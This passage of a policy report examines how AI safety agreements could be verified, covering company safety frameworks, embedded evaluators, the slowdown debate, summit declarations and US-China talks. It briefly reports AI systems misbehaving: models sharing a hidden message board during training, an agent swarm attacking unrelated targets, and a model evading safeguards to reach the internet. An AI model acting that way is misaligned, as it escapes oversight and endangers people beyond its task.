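The latest Budget provided another £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of this is for testing.

Britain also funds more speculative work through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop mathematical proofs that an AI system will stay within set limits. Such proofs would verify a system's behaviour rather than a party's compliance with an agreement, though they could help show compliance if the agreement required developers to supply them.

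David Dalrymple, who has led the programme, also co-wrote a 2025 proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A secure processor would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor how people used the chip, and block uses that broke agreed rules. Rival states could in principle inspect the design and rely on it without seeing each other's code. The proposal is research and does not represent British policy. ARIA chooses its projects independently of ministers, and funding research doesn't commit the government to using the results.

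In her September letter, Onwurah objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay in post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA's independence would also matter for verification research, because a rival government would want to know whether a frontier developer had influenced the tools meant to check that developer.

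Burnham's November statement does not mention chip registries, location verification or on-chip controls. It refers to data centres only as sites that need better protection from cyberattacks. The proposed compact would therefore give nobody a way to find an undeclared model.

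## What the leading AI companies have said

The leading AI companies say developers should test their models for severe dangers and publish the rules they follow. They disagree about how much outsiders should see and whether a government should be able to stop a model. Anthropic now asks for some of the strictest controls, including evaluators stationed inside every frontier developer and a legal power to block training. Several company leaders have also called for international oversight.

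### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More companies had joined by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and their core is a procedure that each company runs for itself:

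1. The company decides which severe risks would be intolerable and sets thresholds for them, with advice from its home government where appropriate.
2. It assesses each frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
3. It explains how it will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. If it cannot keep them there, it does not develop or release the model.
5. It publishes all this in a safety framework, which was due by the Paris summit of February 2025.

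The text is much less strict about outside involvement. Companies should, "as appropriate", consider test results from independent evaluators and their home governments, and share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. The last commitment is to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could therefore keep every commitment without allowing any outside testing.

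The references to home governments also limit how much the text could help with verification between states. Zhipu would share confidential information with the Chinese government and OpenAI with the US government, so neither government would learn anything about the other's developers.

### The Chinese companies' commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which works under a think tank of the industry ministry, organised the signing. The six commitments match the Seoul text fairly closely on internal management but hardly at all on limits.

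| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese companies, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility within the company | Assign roles and enough resources | Set up a safety team and a system for managing risk |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Test models for safety, including by attacking them as an adversary would |
| Intolerable risk | Define thresholds and explain them | No thresholds |
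| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | No promise to stop |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data, and secure software and hardware |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works | Disclose safety practices and the model's abilities and limits |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results where appropriate, and explain their part, if any | No promise of access |
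| Government access | Share sensitive details with the home government where appropriate | No separate promise |
| Research | Keep improving the ability to meet the other commitments | Study the safety of frontier systems |
| Checks by another state | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The most important difference is that the Chinese text does not include a promise to stop. Seoul signatories have at least said that there are models they would not build, so outsiders can ask them where that line is.

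The missing promise on government access matters less than it seems. Chinese law already requires companies to submit their public chatbots to regulators, so they had little reason to volunteer this. Zhipu signed both texts, so it evidently saw no conflict between them. In July 2025 the alliance issued an expanded version that added promises on frontier risks and international cooperation, though promising to cooperate falls far short of accepting inspections.

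### Self-testing under published frameworks

The large American developers have all published frameworks of the kind the Seoul text describes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit.

| Company | Framework | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, AI that automates research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023, revised April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
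| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024, revised in 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, manipulation, resistance to human control |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated research |
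| xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft February 2025, revised August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control |

These frameworks would help a verifier because they put a company's rules in writing, but some rules would be much easier to check than others. xAI's August 2025 framework is unusually specific. It limits how often a model may lie on a public honesty test to less than half the time. An outsider could repeat that test, although passing it does not prove much. Meta says it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. This is a stronger promise, but it depends on Meta's own judgement of the risk.

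OpenAI's 2025 revision also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. A developer whose restraint depends on its rivals' restraint has a practical reason to want reliable information about what they are doing.

Chinese developers have published less about severe risks. DeepSeek included safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, and acknowledged that the model became considerably easier to misuse without its external filters. Anyone can download R1's weights and run the model without those filters.

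California has since turned part of this practice into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer still writes its own framework but can now be penalized for violating it.

### Access for outside evaluators

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models, and companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have also promised outside testing. The White House accord of September 2026 extended the idea of an outside check to Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

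*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for audits and for safeguards against models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Two weeks earlier, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had proposed a more intrusive check, asking every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down.

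The case for embedded evaluators is that a tester who receives a finished model can find out what it does, but not what happened while the company was training it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's models shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the Hugging Face hack. An embedded evaluator might also have missed the message board, but would at least have had access to the training records.

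Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by late November the company had brought in METR and SecureBio, which evaluate AI for dangerous abilities, and the consultancy Accenture. On the scale used here, Anthropic has endorsed embedded evaluators by name, while the accord's other signatories have endorsed an outside auditor, who may visit and read the company's records but does not stay.

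### Government power to block a model

Companies have changed their positions most on this question. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft also proposed licences that month, for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Google preferred existing regulators, with technical advice from NIST, to a single new department for AI.

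Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. This view was close to the Trump administration's and far from OpenAI's earlier one.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required annual independent audits of the largest AI developers and let the state's attorney general sue them over serious dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, so it was not rejecting audits altogether. After securing amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and xAI's Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. The governor vetoed the bill.

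Anthropic has asked for more regulation over time. In a statement on the Paris summit in February 2025, it asked governments to make companies publish their safety plans and to support measurement of severe risks, including by outside evaluators. It did not ask for governments to be able to stop a model. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises his plan, under which models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside tests for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), and the government could block an unsafe release.

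In November he extended the proposed power to training, so that it would also reach models a company has not yet released.

### Checks between states

OpenAI made the most explicit early proposal for international inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. An international authority would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. They also suggested tracking computing power and energy use.

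They expected companies to adopt some of the future agency's rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries to put the rules into law later. The agency would deal with dangers to humanity as a whole, while each country would decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

On this report's scale, the post endorsed on-site inspection and outside testing. Tracking compute would be compatible with a chip registry. But the post did not discuss how to persuade China or the United States to admit inspectors, or what would happen if either refused.

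OpenAI's leaders have continued to support international coordination on AI. Altman said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the world might need a body like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that international coordination "needs to become a top priority for governments" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Such limits would need checking, possibly by inspectors, but OpenAI's details on how inspection would work have not changed since 2023.

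Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in early 2025. He suggested an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, along with a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, discussed AI that improves itself and called for coordination that each side could verify and that would make a global slowdown possible if one became necessary. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter in reply, points out that the Institute had not said who would run or pay for such a system. Funding matters because a verifier that depends on the companies, or on one government, would have trouble convincing everyone else.

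The administration's rejection of centralised international control is an obstacle to these plans, because American companies can ask for an international inspectorate but only the US government could admit one.

### The call for slower development

As of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories reasoned that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted governments to be able to slow development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Verification is part of the ability to slow down, because a state cannot realistically choose to do so if it cannot check whether its rivals are doing the same.

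Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI head of safety Saachi Jain signed it.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown on September 12, because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and because, in the Hugging Face hack, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said he had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but current models would give them plenty to study in the time gained.

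Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slower development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). These were mostly brief remarks, and it is easier to support a slowdown than to accept verification.

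Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which turns the idea into an outline for American law. The table summarizes both essays and draws on Parekh's and Johnson's accounts for some of the later details.

| Subject | September essay | November essay | What Anthropic says it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer should admit them, and governments should require it | The law should require them | Admitted outside evaluators with employee-like access |
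| Government power to block | Democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government support | The government should be able to block both release and internal training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Waiting period | No fixed period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
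| China | Coordinate as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously | Pursue coordination and keep export controls | Nothing it can do alone, though it welcomed the new US-China incident channel |

Under the November plan, developers would also assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers would then examine the models. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier.

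The waiting period would be hard to verify. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1. Under Anthropic's experiment, its researchers could start using the model to improve future ones on March 15. Under the proposed law, they would have to wait until some date between April 30 and May 30. They could use it for safety and security work throughout. From outside, this work would look the same as work on future models, because both run on the same chips and may involve the same staff. An embedded evaluator, unlike a satellite or a power meter, could read the researchers' requests to the model and judge what they were for.

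According to Johnson, Amodei considers two ways to slow development more broadly. One would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The other would block a new model until its developer had safeguards to match its abilities. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making safer technology, and he suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. A rival state would probably find the computing limit easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and hours, though they would still have to separate research from other uses. To check the safeguards requirement, inspectors would have to agree on whether a safeguard was good enough.

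Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now following. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

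Amodei's position on China has shifted more than his tone suggests. In January 2026 he thought authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies slowed down, because nothing could enforce an agreement. He still considers a complete halt unworkable and still wants to deny China advanced chips, but he now treats verifying a more limited agreement as a problem to work on. His position is compatible with mutual inspection but doesn't endorse it, since neither essay's main proposals include Chinese inspectors at Anthropic.

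The Toda Peace Institute argues that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on democracies if the danger is as great as he believes. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance, drawing on experience from arms control. Amodei's sequence has a practical advantage, because companies can admit evaluators now and governments can learn from what they find. But Beijing would give little weight to evaluators chosen by Anthropic, and it might see rules that democracies had already settled as the work of the exclusive groups it objects to.

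### Capture, self-policing and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He had accused Anthropic of the same in October 2025. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the slowdown a "moat", a barrier that protects the leading companies. A slowdown could preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed it. A large company can also afford a permanent team of evaluators more easily than a challenger can.

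Parts of the plan fit the accusation poorly. Its duties would not fall on small companies far from the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own benefit would normally want the opposite on both points. Still, the plan would most affect challengers just behind the leaders, who would be right to ask who defines "significantly more capable". The charge is a good reason to keep Anthropic out of writing that definition, but it does not show that the evaluators would be useless.

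The political scientist Dave Karpf worries instead that the industry cannot restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that those supervisors have an effect because the state can punish the bank, and that METR has no such power. He also notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

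Amodei answers much of this in his November essay, where he asks for mandatory evaluators and a government that can block a model. Until Congress acts, however, Karpf's description is accurate. Anthropic invited its evaluators, and it could end its voluntary steps, which it calls experiments. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic's lead over its American rivals is seldom more than a few months. Even so, Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious sacrifice.

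Mowshowitz supports the proposed rules on state law and liability but thinks even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "woefully inadequate". On that view, an evaluator could confirm that a company had kept all its promises and the model might still be dangerous, because the promises themselves were too weak.

The companies also face a legal problem if they slow down together. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

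The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products could be such an agreement. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But the subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same essay is fairly weak evidence of that. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrict them all.

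Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

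The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons leaves each company free to compete. A private pact to wait 90 days before using a new model would be much riskier, and to enforce it, rivals would have to monitor one another's research, directly or through someone acting for them. If Congress imposed the same wait, the companies would need no pact, because they would be obeying a law and the government could check their compliance.

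## What governments have signed or agreed together

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly agreed in joint texts that developers should test powerful AI and that people should stay in control of it. None of these texts lets one government check whether another is complying. The United States and China have gone a little further by agreeing to hold regular talks and to warn each other of AI incidents, though neither has said publicly what counts as an incident.

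### Four summit declarations

The international AI summits have each ended with a statement for governments to sign. All four statements are non-binding.

| Text | Who signed | Who stayed out | What it says on testing | Right to check another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | Developers of the most powerful systems have a special duty to test them | None |
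| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK | China | Governments will work out thresholds for severe risk | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, with the EU | The US and the UK | No specific duty | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | None |

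China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration left each country free to deal with the danger in its own way. China's delegate, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, said at the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop AI, and China still says so.

Governments made a more practical arrangement at Bletchley the next day, without China. Ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers discussed testing new models for dangers to national security and society, before and after release. The British government had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries. The resulting statement by the British chair was not legally binding, and British MPs later concluded that some developers had not kept to it. Full compliance would only have let friendly governments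 test companies' models. But the arrangement set a pattern in which China signs general principles but takes no part in the testing done by the United States and its partners.

The Seoul statement is the most useful of the four to a verifier because ministers promised to identify thresholds that an inspector could check a model against. Beyond these thresholds, a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Ministers named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving real help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign, and apparently did not publish a reason. The governments failed to agree on any thresholds by the Paris summit, where the companies' own safety frameworks were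 also due.

France gave the Paris summit a broader agenda, including jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. The US and British governments both declined to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A tougher text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have strengthened US opposition.

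A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and lists voluntary projects, including a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the administration's rejection of global governance. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration leaves every country free to do as it likes. The signature shows that the administration will join a multilateral text on AI, even one that China has also signed, if the text is not binding.

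### The network of state institutes

Government testing bodies have made more progress than ministers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 Britain became its coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American and British institutes had already done.

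China was not among the founders. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several Chinese research bodies. Asia Society calls it an emerging technical network and finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to assess frontier risks.

A joint exercise that Singapore led in 2025 shows the kind of work the network does. The testers wanted to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages, and whether different institutes could measure this in the same way. They proceeded as follows:

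1. They chose two open-weight models.
2. They translated test questions into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. With English, the exercise covered ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.
3. They put the questions to the models. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into dropping its safeguards.
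4. Another AI model graded the answers, and people graded them too.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied, so its marks did not always match the human reviewers' marks.

The second finding matters more for verification. Suppose a treaty required models to comply with no more than 1 per cent of harmful requests. An American institute using an automated grader might find a rate of 0.8 per cent, while a Chinese institute using human reviewers found 1.5 per cent for the same model. The model would pass the American test but fail the Chinese one, and each government could accuse the other of bias. Rivals would have to agree on details such as the grading method before they relied on each other's results. The network is working out such details among countries that already get on fairly well.

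The exercise did not check any government's conduct. Members join voluntarily, and no member has a right to test a model that another member or its companies do not want to share.

### The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

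The United States was silent about the Panel in August 2025, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the General Assembly's appointment of the Panel's members, with 117 countries in favour. The American delegate called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The US objection to the Dialogue is its general objection to global governance, which Kratsios stated a day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025.

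China supports both bodies, and this support exposes it to little scrutiny. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and because it works from existing research, it cannot visit laboratories or demand access to models. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion.

Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the Panel, despite the American vote. If they agreed on what the evidence shows about a danger such as models evading oversight, negotiators would have a description of it that neither government had written. That could help negotiators decide what to verify, but it would not help them carry out the verification, least of all in armed forces, which the resolution does not cover.

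### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, an official from the National Security Council and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither government gave its arms control officials the lead.

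In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders signed nothing, but both governments published this commitment in their official accounts of the meeting, which is better evidence of agreement than one side's account alone.

The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance. Adding one would be extremely hard, because inspectors would have to examine how a nuclear power gives and confirms launch orders, which is among any state's most closely guarded information. The commitment is credible mainly because neither leader would want a machine to make the launch decision instead of him.

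The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump. Asia Society attributes this largely to staffing. General diplomats had run the talks, and neither side had a technical body with the authority to continue them when the administration changed.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the summit, said the new agreement promised to end a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety.

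The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. On May 19 China's foreign ministry said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The Chinese statement mentions neither a protocol nor non-state actors.

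In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee argues that this worry gave Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider including China in shared defensive uses of models like Mythos.

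These incentives favour warnings and shared defences, but not necessarily inspections. A government that fears a rival's hacking tools will be reluctant to show that rival its own weak points.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first talks on AI during the latest round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

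Trump lowered expectations on the morning of his meeting with Xi. In his post about keeping AI as it was, he wrote, "That is China's position also", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi had spent the summer calling for monitoring and emergency response systems, so Trump's account of China's position was at best incomplete.

The summit nevertheless produced the most closely matched US and Chinese statements since Lima. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. On the scale used here, both have endorsed an incident channel in official documents. It is the only mechanism they have jointly endorsed for use between themselves.

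The wording differs in two small ways. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, whereas the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November". Neither difference changes what the countries agreed to do, but even the name of the dialogue differs between the two documents, so it is risky to rely on one side's account.

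CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work is separate from the AI channel, though a serious incident could easily involve both.

### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19. After this meeting the American and Chinese accounts diverged again.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What both accounts support |
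|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | A shared principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Constructive exchanges and a dialogue between governments | Talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Talks and a channel |
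| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions | Xi: guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Further cooperation, and concern about the risks |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, but the words it quotes from Trump are weaker. He said that the two had a strong interest in the subject and that "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He said of the meaning of "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition."

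The Chinese readouts do not confirm even that much. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention guardrails, testing or military decisions. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language version adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, a list that makes super intelligence sound more like an area for business than a danger to contain.

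Trump's speech against regulation at the Asia-Pacific meeting that day also makes a firm agreement on guardrails less likely. Both presidents probably thought some limits would be sensible but did not discuss which ones. An inspector would have nothing to verify, and a later negotiator could take the phrase to mean almost anything.

### The accord on military decisions

In a CNBC interview on November 20, Bessent gave the fullest account of a second agreement. AsiaOne reports that he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said competition over AI would not affect it.

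If Beijing shares this understanding, it goes well beyond the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker, because both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas an American official described this understanding on television a day later. China's omission does not prove that Xi disagreed. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that China left rare earths out of its readouts after the May summit while the White House publicized Chinese commitments on them, and suggests that Beijing may have wanted to keep its flexibility. Beijing may have had the same motive in November, in which case it would not want to be held to Bessent's version.

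Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing its route or a missile defence system firing at an incoming rocket, decisions that people are often too slow to supervise. "Major military actions" might cover only the decision to start an operation, and let AI choose targets once the operation had begun. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the accord will work.

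If an AI system proposes 400 targets and an officer approves the list in two minutes, a human was involved but may have exercised almost no judgment. To check whether human control was more than a formality, a verifier would need to know how long officers had to decide, what they saw and how often they overruled the system. Sharing those records would also show a rival how the armed forces plan to fight. Satellite images would not help, because a drone looks the same from above whether or not it is under human control.

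The accord may still be useful without verification, though it depends on self-restraint, much as Lima does. Each side could tell its own commanders not to buy systems that launch attacks by themselves, and could expect some embarrassment if the other side exposed its breach.

### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent made his most promising remark for verification nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, in a prepared speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems".

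On this report's scale, the United States has endorsed an exchange of test methods through an official's remark. China has endorsed testing in its policy documents and agreed to discuss risks, so the exchange is consistent with its stated positions. Its readouts from Shenzhen mention neither the exchange nor the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for around that time.

An exchange could be as simple as each side presenting slides on the dangers it tests for. The two sides would learn more from a technical exchange in which both ran the same test on the same open-weight model and compared results, as the network of institutes has done. Neither side would need to reveal an unreleased model. Bessent described something much more limited than either country testing the other's models.

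In practice, it is hard to decide who would do the exchanging. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who can test frontier models are not the people with power. On the American side, Bessent has the president's backing but a small staff with little background in AI, while CAISI has the most expertise but no authority over developers. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the administration put the new executive order into effect.

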